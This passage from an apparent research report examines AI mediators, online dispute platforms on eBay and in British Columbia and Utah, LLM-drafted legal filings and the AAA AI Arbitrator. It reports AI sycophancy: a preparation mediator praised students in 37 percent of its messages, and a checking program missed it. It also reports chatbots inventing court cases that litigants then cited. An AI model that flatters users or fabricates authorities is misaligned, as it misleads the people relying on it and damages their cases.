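| Novice human | 50 | 58% | No significant change | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | No significant change | |

Disputes mediated by the AI ended in impasse least often, but the differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more. Confirming a real gap of 7 points between an AI mediator and no mediator would take roughly 800 disputes in each group. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether AI mediators help people settle.

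The AI mediator had a clearer effect on emotion. An LLM scored the emotions in each seller's messages just before and after the mediator wrote. Because people often cool down a little after a heated moment anyway, the researchers also measured the change in disputes with no mediator, at the points where the AI would have stepped in. Only the sellers with the AI mediator calmed down significantly. This counts against a common view, repeated in *AI Mediation* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, that generative AI is ill-equipped to help parties with strong emotions.

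This is weak evidence, though, because the fall was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the scoring was rough. When people rated a sample of the same messages, their ratings agreed moderately with the LLM's on anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all on sadness or fear. Positive emotions also rose after the AI's messages, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professionals said they encourage parties to express emotion freely, so many mediators would also question the aim of calming the parties. A seller may have become calmer because they felt heard or because they gave up on being heard.

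The AI and the novices differed most in what they suggested. In one message, the AI offered a choice between two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise and the seller would remove the review and give a 20 percent store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping, and both would post neutral updates. A typical novice told the parties that they would both have to compromise.

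The AI mediator seems to have produced better deals only when the two sides had different priorities. Hale and Gratch measured this difference as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' points, which is zero when both spread their points in the same proportions. A seller with average preferences comes out at about 0.08, because both sides care most about the refund. As the difference grew, sellers with the AI mediator scored increasingly better than sellers with a novice (p = 0.04). The same pattern narrowly missed significance for the two sides' total (p = 0.056) and was not significant for the buyer alone. The scores also depend on the priorities participants stated, and the ranking they gave after the dispute matched their earlier one only moderately.

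Hale and Gratch suggest that LLMs may be evaluative mediators by nature, because they readily propose solutions. Every mediator had instructions to let the parties resolve the dispute on their own if possible, but the AI still stepped in about seven times per dispute. Two years earlier, however, Tan and colleagues found that human mediators were more inclined than GPT-4o to propose specific solutions. The tendency may depend on the model, the prompt and how much the mediator knows. For example, a mediator who can see both sides' points has an obvious reason to suggest trades.

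The AI buyer is the experiment's biggest weakness. When two people play this scenario, about one dispute in five ends in impasse. With GPT-4o as the buyer and no mediator, more than half ended that way, so the sellers faced a different and harder dispute. GPT-4o also read the AI mediator's suggestions and may have followed them more readily than an angry person would, which could have calmed the seller. The sellers learned only at the end which of the other participants were AI. A platform that disclosed this at the start might get different results.

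### Preparing one side at a time

Experienced mediators often talk to each party alone before a joint session, but many skip this for lack of time. In a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, 34 percent did no substantive preparation of this kind in civil cases and 61 percent did none in family cases. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an LLM system to hold these private conversations and, unusually for this field, compared it with professional mediators.

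Students prepared for a dispute with two imaginary roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them spent eight to ten minutes with the AI, and eighteen with a human professional. The AI system uses several copies of GPT-4o. One estimates what the student cares about, another holds the conversation, a third checks each message before the student sees it, and a fourth writes a report for the human mediator who will run the joint session.

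Students' trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale, whether they spoke to the AI or a professional, and their confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose slightly more. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professionals. Only the students who spoke to a person became significantly more confident about negotiating.

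The transcripts showed a problem that did not appear in the ratings. The AI agreed with or praised the student in 37 percent of its messages, compared with 19 percent for the professionals. Afterwards, the students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, and those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important. Preparation is meant to make people more flexible, but the AI's flattery seems to have made the students hold to their positions more firmly. The checking program let almost all of the flattery through because no single compliment broke a rule.

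Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions so that the AI would challenge vague answers and ask what the student would do if the plan failed. In a second test with 22 students, the rate of praise fell to 17 percent, and the rise in trust shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The sample is too small to show whether the new instructions caused these drops, but a company choosing between the two versions by user ratings might well choose the more flattering one.

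No negotiation followed in either test, so nobody knows whether the prepared students would have reached better agreements. A system that takes input from only one person also can't find a trade, because it has no information about what the others want.

### A second proposal after the deal

People who reach agreement often miss gains they could have made. A meta-analysis of 32 studies found that in about one agreement in five, the two sides wanted the same thing on some issue and still failed to agree on it. They had hidden what they wanted or assumed that the other side wanted the opposite.

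In 1985 the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed post-settlement settlement. After the parties have negotiated a deal, a neutral third party talks to each side in private, looks for terms that both would prefer, and offers them a new agreement. It replaces the original only if both sides accept.

Revealing secrets is less risky once the parties have a deal. Suppose a business needs a web address in time for a product launch. While the price is open, the buyer hides the deadline because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once they have agreed on $2,500, the seller can no longer use the deadline that way, because the buyer would reject any higher price the neutral proposed and pay $2,500. The seller, who had avoided seeming eager, can now admit to wanting a quick sale too, and the neutral can add an early closing date that suits both.

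An experiment on auctions for building contracts supports this reasoning. The suppliers knew which location the buyer valued most, but telling the buyer before the auction could lower the price. Forty-two percent of suppliers asked before the auction recommended that location, compared with 94 percent of winners asked afterwards.

Yang and Nyarko tested an LLM as a neutral that proposes a new settlement after the parties have made a deal. In January 2026 they recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain, which a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business wanted. Half the pairs stopped when they had a deal. In the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for three minutes each. It had access to their agreement and chat but not to their private instructions, though participants could paste in as much of those as they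 liked. A second GPT-4.1 program then read both interviews and wrote a new proposal.

Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 percent. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. People in the pairs with the AI rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the other pairs. They also thought the agreement was fairer.

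The proposals did not change the price in 73 of the 75 pairs. They added terms that the parties had mostly not discussed, such as when and how to pay, who covers the transfer fee, and what the seller guarantees about the domain. Every AI proposal included such terms, compared with only 16 percent of the original agreements in the same group.

Some of these terms would appear in any standard sales contract, so a good template might have produced part of the gain without interviews. Some others were unpopular. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people who expressed a view on it clearly wanted it. The private interviews let the AI drop such ideas before making a proposal.

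The rise in satisfaction is harder to interpret than the acceptance rate. The pairs without the AI had no interview, and the other pairs were told in the instructions that the system would look for "win-win improvements". People may feel better about a deal after being asked what they want, even if the deal doesn't change. A comparison group that had the interview but kept the original deal would show whether this explains the rise. The researchers also measured satisfaction immediately, and the participants did not have to live with the terms.

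Earlier software for the same purpose did much worse. In a 1997 study, 14 pairs with an inefficient deal reached the post-settlement stage. Six of them reopened their deal, and three improved it. In a 2016 study of a web system called Inspire, 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement ended with a better deal. Those systems calculated better packages from points that people had entered before negotiating, but people in the 1997 study reported that their priorities had since changed. To adopt a suggestion, they also had to start bargaining again, which many found unpleasant. With an LLM, people can say what they want now, and they only have to accept or reject a proposal.

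The two sets of figures measure different things, though. The older studies counted deals that scored higher on the parties' stated preferences, while Yang and Nyarko counted proposals that both sides accepted. Someone with little at stake may accept a clause that looks sensible but is worth nothing to them.

Their experiment also involved a sale, in which neither side had wronged the other. Hale and colleagues distinguish negotiations, in which people look ahead to a possible gain, from disputes, in which they look back at an injustice. Anger can win concessions in a sale, but in a dispute it tends to provoke retaliation. Post-settlement settlement can help only people who have already settled, and in the jersey experiment about half never did.

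The secrets are also different, because some keep part of their value after the deal. A camera seller who has agreed to pay $45 could safely mention a spare lens, which the buyer might prefer to the money. But if the seller admits that the camera's lens cracked before posting, the buyer may have grounds to challenge the settlement. An insurance company has a further reason to stay quiet, because it will face the same lawyers in later claims. For these disputants, much depends on whether they trust the company that stores the interviews.

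At least one commercial product asks parties for confidential information before they have a deal. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes a platform on which a bot called Adri chats privately with each party about what happened and what a settlement might look like, then opens the mediation with a non-binding proposal. Adri suggests terms without analysing the law or estimating who would win. This saves the hours that parties spend on opening positions. But the parties know during the chat that their answers will shape the first proposal, so they have an incentive to exaggerate, as they do with bidding software.

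### Role-play, small stakes and novices

Nobody in these experiments had a real dispute. The sellers of the jersey and the web domain were paid to play a role, and could earn at most $3 more by doing it well. This could bias the results in either direction. Someone with $3 at stake can walk away out of pride more easily than someone with $3,000 at stake, so the jersey disputes may have been unusually hard to settle. But people with little at stake also have little reason to read an AI's proposal closely, so participants may have accepted the domain proposals unusually often.

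Almost all the human mediators were beginners. Bergen and Kraus used professionals, but only to prepare students for a negotiation that never took place. An AI that does better than an untrained mediator is still useful for a dispute over a $100 camera, where the alternative is usually no mediator. For a divorce or a commercial claim, the parties could hire a professional, and these experiments don't show how an AI would compare with one over a whole mediation.

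The studies also did not use the strongest models available. Most used GPT-4o or older models, and the newest model was a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. Better models would probably find more trades, but they would not necessarily flatter people less.

A platform with thousands of small claims could run a much better test. It could randomly assign real disputes to an AI mediator, a trained person or the ordinary complaint form, then check months later whether the parties had kept to their settlements.

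## What software does on consumer platforms and in online courts

Several companies and courts handle thousands of small claims through software. Their systems consist mostly of web forms, message boxes and fixed deadlines, and a person usually decides whatever the parties can't settle. Nearly all the published figures are counts of how cases ended. Nobody assigned the cases at random, so it is hard to tell how much the software contributed.

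### An eBay claim from complaint to refund

Suppose the buyer of the cracked camera paid $100 for it on eBay, and the listing described the lens as perfect. eBay's Money Back Guarantee covers items that never arrive or don't match their description. Schmitz (2019) describes the policy as it stood in August 2018 in *Expanding Access to Remedies Through E-Court Initiatives*.

The buyer files a complaint online within thirty days after the latest estimated delivery date. The seller then has three business days to respond in eBay's online Resolution Center. If the seller refunds the $100, the case ends there. If the seller doesn't reply, or offers too little, the buyer can ask eBay to step in. eBay then assigns a neutral to decide the case based on the facts. eBay can enforce the decision by setting aside the seller's money at PayPal, which processed eBay's payments at the time.

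The software provides a form and sets deadlines, and no step before the neutral's decision requires a judgement about the lens. A seller may well refund the buyer only because eBay can take the money anyway. Schmitz's account includes no machine-learning model, and it predates the LLM tools that a company could now add at any of these steps.

On eBay, claims against buyers depend even more on rules. A seller can file a claim if the buyer hasn't paid within two days. Unless the buyer shows proof of payment or a valid reason for not paying, eBay may credit the seller's fee and refund the cost of relisting the item.

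Organisations have kept using the figure of sixty million disputes a year that Katsh gave for 2010. The University of Haifa still uses it for eBay's "current system". In December 2020 the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that supports American state courts, applied it to online retailers in general. Its article *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* says they settle more than 60 million disputes a year, 90 percent of them without a mediator or judge. Neither organisation names a source. A real count would have changed since 2010, so both are probably repeating the old one.

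The 90 percent figure is also hard to interpret. It could include cases where the seller refunds at once or the buyer gives up, and perhaps cases decided by the company's own staff, who are neither mediators nor judges. Even if both numbers were right, software and the parties would still fail to close six million disputes a year on their own.

Courts can copy eBay's forms and deadlines, but they don't hold the defendant's money before the case starts. Schmitz found in 2019 that ODR had mainly thrived inside companies such as eBay and its Chinese counterpart Alibaba, while most public courts still insisted on meeting in person. Schmitz considered the online courts in Canada and China the most notable exceptions. China opened its first internet court in Hangzhou in 2017, and in 2022 its Supreme People's Court told judges that AI could assist them but could not decide cases in their place.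 The Canadian tribunal publishes unusually detailed figures.

### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal now covers six kinds of dispute, including small claims, condominium disputes and some car accident claims. Most claims can pass through four stages, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*.

A claimant starts with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous tool on the tribunal's website. It presents simple questions and uses the answers to classify the problem, give legal information, offer templates for writing to the other side and select the right application form. The tribunal's vice chairs review and approve the content of this second-generation tool.

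Once the other side has responded, the two can negotiate on a confidential message platform. If that fails, a human case manager tries to help them agree, and the tribunal can turn an agreement into an enforceable order. If they still disagree, a tribunal member reads the evidence and arguments they have uploaded, sometimes holds a video hearing, and makes a decision that courts will enforce. The fees also encourage settlement. Except in vehicle accident cases, the tribunal usually refunds both sides' fees if they agree before the last stage, and for most claims it charges a further fee for a decision.

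As the tribunal describes them, none of these stages uses a learned model, but parties have submitted material generated by LLMs. CTV News' *Court rulings referenced in B.C. condo dispute were AI generated* reports that a couple in a condominium dispute cited ten court decisions that they said came from a conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. The tribunal member found that nine of them did not exist. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments* warns people not to rely on such tools for legal information, and the tribunal's rules forbid fake cases and fake evidence.

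Between April 2024 and March 2025, people used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times and filed 8,806 claims. The tribunal reports that only 25 percent of uses led to a claim, "suggesting many people were able to resolve their disputes independently". That percentage is the total number of claims divided by the total number of uses. Because the tool is anonymous, the tribunal can't tell whether a user who never filed had settled, given up or gone elsewhere, and one person may have used the tool three times before filing once. The ratio also seems to depend at least as much on the kind of dispute as on the tool, ranging from about one claim for every seven uses in condominium disputes to three for every four in one group of car injury cases.

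The tribunal closed 6,928 disputes that year. It classed 54 percent as "resolved by consent" or withdrawn, and its members made final decisions in 23 percent. Another 16 percent ended in default or non-compliance decisions, mostly because the respondent never replied.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal closed 548 small claims in one month of 2026, according to its monthly statistics. Claimants withdrew 232 of them, the parties recorded an agreement in 22, members decided 104, and 190 ended in default or non-compliance decisions. Many claimants withdraw because they have reached an agreement, but others give up, and the statistics don't separate the two groups. The number of settlements could therefore be anywhere from 22 to 254.

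The tribunal's average dispute took 277 days in 2024/25, up from 150 days two years earlier, and small claims took 250. The number of open small claims rose from 4,589 at the end of March 2025 to 6,735 a year later. The tribunal blames rising volumes and too few staff. It can accept claims online at any hour, but case managers and members have to deal with every dispute that the parties don't settle themselves. Salaries and benefits made up C$12.2 million of its C$14.6 million in spending in 2024/25. Each closed dispute cost C$2,109 on average, though small claims, which are capped at C$5,000, generally cost less.

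Defaults are harder to judge. The share of small claims that ended in default or non-compliance decisions fell from 39 percent in 2018/19 to 22 percent in 2024/25. It was 35 percent in the month from 2026, but the tribunal may have cleared a batch of them then. The tribunal generally assumes that a respondent in default is liable. During the year it ruled on 83 requests to cancel such a decision and granted 73, mostly because the respondent had never received the notice. Nobody knows how many other respondents missed the notice and never asked for a cancellation.

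The tribunal also surveys its users, and 80 percent of those who replied in 2024/25 felt it had treated them fairly, while 51 percent thought it had handled their dispute in good time. But the tribunal invited about 11,000 people and only 487 replied, 71 percent of them claimants. People waiting for a member's decision received the survey before they knew whether they had won, so it can't show whether losers accept the decisions.

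The tribunal made 1,598 final decisions in the year, and parties filed only 33 applications for judicial review. A 2024 court ruling illustrates a weakness of deciding cases on uploaded documents. A condominium owner had altered the property and said the president of the owners' council had allowed it. The tribunal found the alterations unauthorised. The British Columbia Supreme Court set that decision aside because the tribunal had not properly considered whether it needed an oral hearing to decide if the president had given permission. People without lawyers may not know to ask for an oral hearing.

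### Utah: fourteen days to register

Utah's courts built their own ODR platform, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Expressions of Interest*, and opened it in September 2018 for debt claims. By late 2026 they listed 48 courts using it for small claims, which can now be up to $20,000.

The Utah Supreme Court's *Standing Order No. 13* (2018) sets deadlines for both parties. After filing a claim, the plaintiff must register on the platform within 7 days, or the court dismisses the case. The defendant has 14 days from receiving the papers to register. If the defendant does not register and has not asked for an exemption, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, so the defendant may lose without a hearing. Missing the deadline is worse for the defendant, who owes the money after a default judgment, while a plaintiff whose case is dismissed can usually sue again.

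If both parties register, a human facilitator joins them in an online chat and normally has 14 days to help them settle. The standing order allows the facilitator to evaluate the claim and any defences, but according to Utah Courts' *Small Claims*, the current public guidance, facilitators cannot predict outcomes or decide legal issues. A 2026 proposal in Utah Courts' *Rules of Court-Annexed Alternative Dispute Resolution* would place them under the state's ethics code for ADR providers. If the parties agree, the facilitator can prepare a settlement form. Otherwise a judge holds a trial, usually 7 to 21 days later.

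Settling has a clear advantage for a defendant who owes the money because the two sides can agree to payment in instalments, which a small claims judge can't order.

No step of this procedure uses a machine-learning model. *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* (Butler, Mauet and colleagues, 2020) lists a chatbot that would speed up the facilitators' chats, but only as an idea for further study.

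That project, at the University of Arizona, ran usability tests of the platform with sixteen people chosen to resemble typical borrowers of personal loans. Those who used the original version had significant difficulty at several points, from the summons to the settlement. The researchers recommended an easier transition from the paper summons to the website, simpler registration and clearer legal information.

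*Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program* (2022), an investigation by the technology news organisation The Markup, describes how that difficulty affected one borrower. Samantha Thompson fell behind on a payday loan, a short-term loan at very high interest, and received a summons in 2021. The papers gave no date or place for a hearing. The warning to register within 14 days was in the middle of the third of five pages, followed by a case-sensitive web address of 55 characters. The next page gave a different address. Thompson missed the notice and learned four weeks later that the court had entered judgment for $671.42 plus $324 in court fees, which the lender could take from her wages. Utah shortened the address and added a scannable code in February 2022, about a year and a half after the Arizona researchers had recommended it.

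### Did defaults go up or down?

Utah's Supreme Court expected ODR to increase participation, but two accounts disagree on whether it did. Justice Deno Himonas, who led the project, gave early figures in Law360's *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice*, before the official evaluation appeared. The Markup later analysed court records from the only two courts with enough data.

| Source | Courts | Default rate before ODR | Default rate with ODR |
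|---|---|---|---|
| Himonas, in Law360 | Pilot, early figures | 71% | 54% |
| The Markup | West Valley City, to January 2021 | 43% | 59% |
| The Markup | Orem, to January 2021 | 51% | 46% |

The accounts differ even on the starting point, though a different way of counting could explain that. Suppose that in 40 of 100 cases the lender drops the case or can't find the borrower, and 43 others end in default. The default rate is 43 percent of all the cases, but about 72 percent of the remaining 60. Leaving out those 40 cases always gives a higher rate, however, so it can't also explain why Himonas's figure with ODR is lower than The Markup's figure for West Valley City. The two figures probably also cover different months, and The Markup's period includes most of the first year of the pandemic.

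The Markup's figures deserve more weight because it published its data and method and covered a longer period. In West Valley City, the default rate stayed at about one in five for claims by individuals but rose from 46 to 62 percent for claims by companies. If the pandemic had caused the rise, it might have raised both rates. But it may have hurt payday-loan borrowers more than other defendants, and five payday lenders filed 83 percent of the court's cases. Comparing one court before and after a change can't separate the effect of the change from that of the pandemic, and in Orem the rate fell slightly.

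The owner of the company that sued Thompson told The Markup that the system favours defendants because they no longer have to miss work or find a babysitter. She had agreed to payments of as little as $10 a month. But the default rate in her company's cases rose from 49 to 65 percent. Such deals may help only the borrowers who log in.

Most defendants don't register to use the online system. The Resolution Systems Institute, an American non-profit that studies court ADR, summarises early data in which 36 percent of defendants registered and half of their cases ended in a settlement or voluntary dismissal, which is about 18 percent of all defendants. Big If True's *Some courts are using this online tool to end debt collection cases* (2020) gives a similar count from July 2020. Of about 2,500 cases in which defendants had received the papers, more than half ended in default and 332, or 13 percent,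 ended in a settlement.

The National Center for State Courts, which evaluated the pilot, found that it led to fewer in-person hearings and shortened most cases by an average of five weeks. Shorter cases don't necessarily benefit defendants, because a case can also end sooner without any negotiation when the defendant can default after two weeks online instead of at a later hearing.

### Low use in other American courts

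The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms* (2022) found more than 80 American courts that had used ODR since 2016. Of the places it examined, only Utah allowed a failure to register to lead directly to a default judgment. Elsewhere, ODR was voluntary or a failure to register sent the case to an ordinary hearing.

The clearest record of what happens without that penalty comes from a twelve-month pilot in Collin County, Texas. Jennifer Shack and Donna Shestowsky evaluated the pilot, and Resolution Systems Institute's *Limited Participation Reduces Success of Otherwise Promising Texas Pilot ODR Program* (2022) summarises the results. The court used a commercial platform, Modria, where the parties could exchange messages for 45 days and bring in a mediator for $40 each.

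| Stage | Cases | Share of cases filed |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 2,148 | 100% |
| Defendant answered the claim | 698 | 32% |
| Court put the case on the platform | 341 | 16% |
| At least one side used the platform | 170 | 8% |
| Both sides used it | 81 | 4% |
| Resolved before trial | about 59 | 3% |

When both sides used the platform, 73 percent of cases ended before trial, about the same rate as for cases that did not use ODR. Two-thirds of the defendants never answered the claim, so the platform could not help them. The most common reason an answered case didn't reach the platform seems to have been that the court lacked an email address for one of the sides. ODR was officially mandatory, but only one of ten litigants who replied to a survey remembered hearing about it.

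New Mexico had worse results, according to Big If True. Over nine months, its courts referred 949 debt cases to online negotiation, and 22 ended in agreement. Plaintiffs made an opening offer in only 21 percent of the cases, because creditors often prefer a judgment, which they need to take money from a debtor's wages, to a promise. Creditors' lawyers also expected debtors to break the agreements, which would send the cases back to court. ODR offered these plaintiffs little they didn't already get by default, so a better chat window would probably not have changed their minds.

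In Franklin County, Ohio, where ODR grew out of a long-established mediation programme, 75 to 80 percent of about 1,500 users resolved their cases, and the platform cost less than $10,000 a year. The mediator in charge was handling 23 disputes at once when Big If True interviewed him, compared with one an hour in person. But he received only cases in which the defendant had responded. Most people with debt cases in the same court never filed an answer and so never reached mediation. The 75 to 80 percent rate is for people who were willing to negotiate, many of whom might have settled in a hallway or by telephone.

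### What a closed case leaves unknown

A count of closed disputes omits people who never filed. On eBay, a buyer who thinks $12 isn't worth filling out a form for isn't counted. In debt cases, the people missing are more often defendants, because the lender has already filed and knows the system. The company that sued Thompson had filed 363 ODR cases in West Valley City before hers.

Fast, cheap procedures can also bring in new claims that reformers did not have in mind. Chris Peterson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Markup that lower costs would lead high-interest lenders to sue more borrowers. The judge who oversees the West Valley City court thought the lenders would have sued anyway. The default rate can't show who is right, because it is a share of the cases filed and could stay the same even if filings doubled.

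A settlement also doesn't show that the amount was right. Creditors sometimes sue the wrong person or for the wrong sum, and a defendant who doesn't know this may agree to pay a debt that nobody could have collected. At first, New Mexico's platform didn't mention possible defences. After consumer advocates complained, the courts added questions about whether the defendant owed the debt and whether they had filed for bankruptcy. Some officials worried that this favoured defendants, but leaving the questions out isn't neutral either when only one side has a lawyer. April Kuehnhoff of the National Consumer Law Center told Big If True that without a neutral person to guide the parties, courts would be building "virtual versions of hallway negotiations", in which creditors' lawyers press unrepresented people to settle a few minutes before a hearing.

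Taking part may even cost defendants money. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Utah Is Using Data to Drive Debt Litigation Reform* (2022) reports that the median debt judgment in Utah's district courts, which hear larger cases and don't use the small-claims platform, was 32 percent higher than the amount the creditor had first asked for. Defendants who responded often ended up owing far more than the original debt, largely because of lawyers' fees and court-awarded damages. In small claims, Himonas told Law360 that the average ODR settlement was 5 percent higher than the underlying claim. A default judgment can't exceed the amount in the claim, so a borrower could log in, negotiate and agree to pay slightly more than someone who ignored the summons. The extra 5 percent might be interest or court costs, and paying $50 a month may be worth it to avoid losing part of a wage without warning. Settlement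 and default rates wouldn't show which borrower was better off.

Utah could answer some of these questions with data it already has. It added courts to the platform gradually, from one in 2018 to 29 in 2022 and 48 by late 2026. For any given month, researchers could compare the courts that had started with those that hadn't, which would remove the effect of events common to all of them, such as the pandemic. They could also sample default judgments from each group and check whether the defendant had received the papers, whether the debt was valid and how much the lender eventually collected.

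## Drafting parties' papers and arbitration awards

British Columbia's tribunal decides most contested claims from what the two sides upload, so a party who writes badly is at a disadvantage. LLMs can now draft submissions for anyone, and since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered software that drafts arbitration decisions.

### Papers written for the parties

Suppose the buyer of the cracked camera pastes the listing and the seller's messages into an LLM and asks for a claim, a chronology and, later, a reply to the seller's defence. Writing the chronology is mostly sorting, and the buyer can check each line against the messages. Omissions are harder to spot. If the buyer wrote on May 3 that the camera worked fine and mentioned the crack only on May 9, an LLM told to help the buyer may leave out the first message, which the seller will then produce. The claim and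 the reply are riskier because they need law as well as facts, and few buyers can tell whether a fluent legal argument is sound.

These tools save people with legal training a lot of time. For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six legal tasks to do with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up real sources, or with no AI. Productivity rose by 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview, depending on the task, and by 38 to 115 percent with Vincent. But o1-preview also introduced more invented material, while Vincent added hardly any. Most people arguing over $100 lack a law student's rough sense of what a real case looks like, so they are less likely to notice an invented one.

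In 2023, Felicity Harber, who had no lawyer, appealed to a British tax tribunal against a penalty of about £3,265 for not reporting a capital gain. She gave the tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers with similar excuses had won, but none of those decisions existed. In its ruling, *Harber v HMRC*, the tribunal noted American spellings and repeated phrases in the summaries and concluded that an LLM had probably produced them. It accepted that Harber hadn't known the cases were invented, and dismissed the appeal because her excuse was not good enough. It also observed that invented cases waste the time and money of the other side and of the tribunal, which has to look for them.

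Hiring a lawyer doesn't always prevent this. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim for about £90 million against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research, partly with generative AI, and the solicitor relied on it without checking. American courts have disciplined several lawyers for similar citations, and judges have faced criticism for AI errors in their own rulings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

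Invented cases are at least easy to catch, since anyone with a legal database can look them up. A slight error in the summary of a real case takes much longer to find. An LLM can also turn a two-page complaint into twenty pages in a minute, at almost no cost to the buyer, and then the seller has to answer all twenty and a tribunal member has to read both sides' papers. SquareTrade's old web forms avoided this by asking short questions and leaving little room for anything else.

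An LLM can also write the agreement that ends the dispute. Suppose the seller agrees to pay $45 and post the spare lens. If the parties write down only that, they leave open when the money is due and what happens if the lens doesn't fit. The program in Yang and Nyarko's experiment was good at filling such gaps, and all its proposals covered terms that most of the human agreements left out.

The same thoroughness can do harm, because many standard settlements include a clause in which each side gives up all its claims against the other. If the buyer is also waiting for a tripod from the same seller, that clause ends the tripod claim too, and nothing in a conversation about a lens would prompt the buyer to object. Before signing, the buyer should at least ask which rights each clause gives up.

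Software also drafts the clauses that send future disputes to arbitration or mediation. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) covers ClauseBuilder AI, the American Arbitration Association's tool for writing these clauses. The Association earns fees from the cases it administers, so it is a clear example of Lodder's fifth party, a provider with its own interest in what the software produces.

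### From opt-in to award

The American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. Because the tool is limited to documents-only cases, nobody has to judge whether a witness is telling the truth.

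Suppose a drywall subcontractor claims $48,000 in unpaid invoices from a general contractor, who says that $9,000 of the work was defective. Both companies must agree to use the AI Arbitrator, either in their contract or after the dispute arises. If one refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The companies also choose whether the award is binding. Until a July 2026 update, the filing form selected a binding award by default, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes*. The platform handles only claims for money. It does not offer binding arbitration in California, where the state Senate had voted in January to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

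Each company then uploads a position statement with its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software extracts the claims and summarises them along with the exhibits and the law, and each company can correct the summary of its own material. The software then writes an account of the whole case, with both sides' positions, the key issues and a timeline. The companies can comment on this account, and the human arbitrator sees their comments.

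The software next summarises the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit, and then analyses each one. After the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis, the software drafts a proposed award, which the arbitrator revises, signs and issues. According to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's web page for the product, the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft.

So the companies check the part they know best, their own arguments. The subcontractor will notice if the summary leaves out an invoice. But suppose the analysis counts calendar days where the contract counts business days, and so treats the subcontractor's notice of extra work as two days late. The subcontractor would learn of the mistake only from the signed award, when it is hard to undo. Parties in an ordinary arbitration don't see drafts either. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel,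 suggests that the summaries may make this process more transparent than the usual one.

The software also has ordinary faults. According to the July release notes, the case highlights page may wrongly show that a claimant submitted no position statement, and the analysis of key issues sometimes fails to appear. The Association asks users who see these faults to get in touch so that it can confirm the arbitrator has everything. This depends on somebody noticing the fault, and an arbitrator who reads only the highlights without going back to the original documents may not.

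### What the system learned from

The American Arbitration Association built its AI arbitrator with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Experts then labelled examples to refine the system, and construction lawyers and arbitrators tested each stage. According to the law firm Aceris Law, the Association chose construction because awards in that field usually give detailed reasons, which let developers trace how arbitrators weighed the evidence.

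It isn't clear how the system uses the 1,500 awards. It runs on OpenAI models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, an extract from an article in The Verge. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes carefully written prompts and retrieval, in which software searches a fixed set of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. "Trained" could therefore mean that the awards changed the model's internal numbers, that they shaped the prompts, or that the model looks them up as it works.

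Best Lawyers asks which cases the Association chose and who won them. If contractors won most of the late-notice disputes in the collection, the system may favor contractors in new ones. That would be right if the contracts were clear, but unfair if the subcontractors lost because they had no lawyers.

Another weakness of awards as training data is that arbitrators write up the facts after they know the result, as tribunals did in the employment rulings that Watson and colleagues studied. A system trained on awards learns from tidy accounts of the facts, but in a live case it receives two contradictory ones. The expert labelling may have been meant to correct for this.

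Before the launch, the Association compared the system's output with completed cases. *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026), a set of slides by the Association's technology chief for a United Nations trade law meeting, gives the standard as "human parity", not perfection. That standard is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how often human arbitrators agree with each other. If two arbitrators given the same file would choose the same winner 85 percent of the time, a system that matches the real award 85 percent of the time is as good as a second arbitrator. The slides give neither rate. A match would also be weak evidence if the test cases were among the 1,500 awards.

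### Forecasts and results

The American Arbitration Association has offered several forecasts of what parties will save. The earliest, according to Aceris Law, was 25 to 30 percent of the time and 30 to 50 percent of the cost. *AI Arbitrator* (2025), an October fact sheet from the Association, gave a lower time saving and attributed the figures to "early testing". In February 2026 the Association gave Bloomberg Government a forecast in days.

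| Source | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aceris Law, earlier forecast | 25–30% less | 30–50% less |
| American Arbitration Association, October 2025 | 20–25% less | At least 35% less |
| Bloomberg Government, February 2026 | 30–45 days instead of 60–75 | |
| American Arbitration Association, December 2026 | 20–25% less | 35–45% less |

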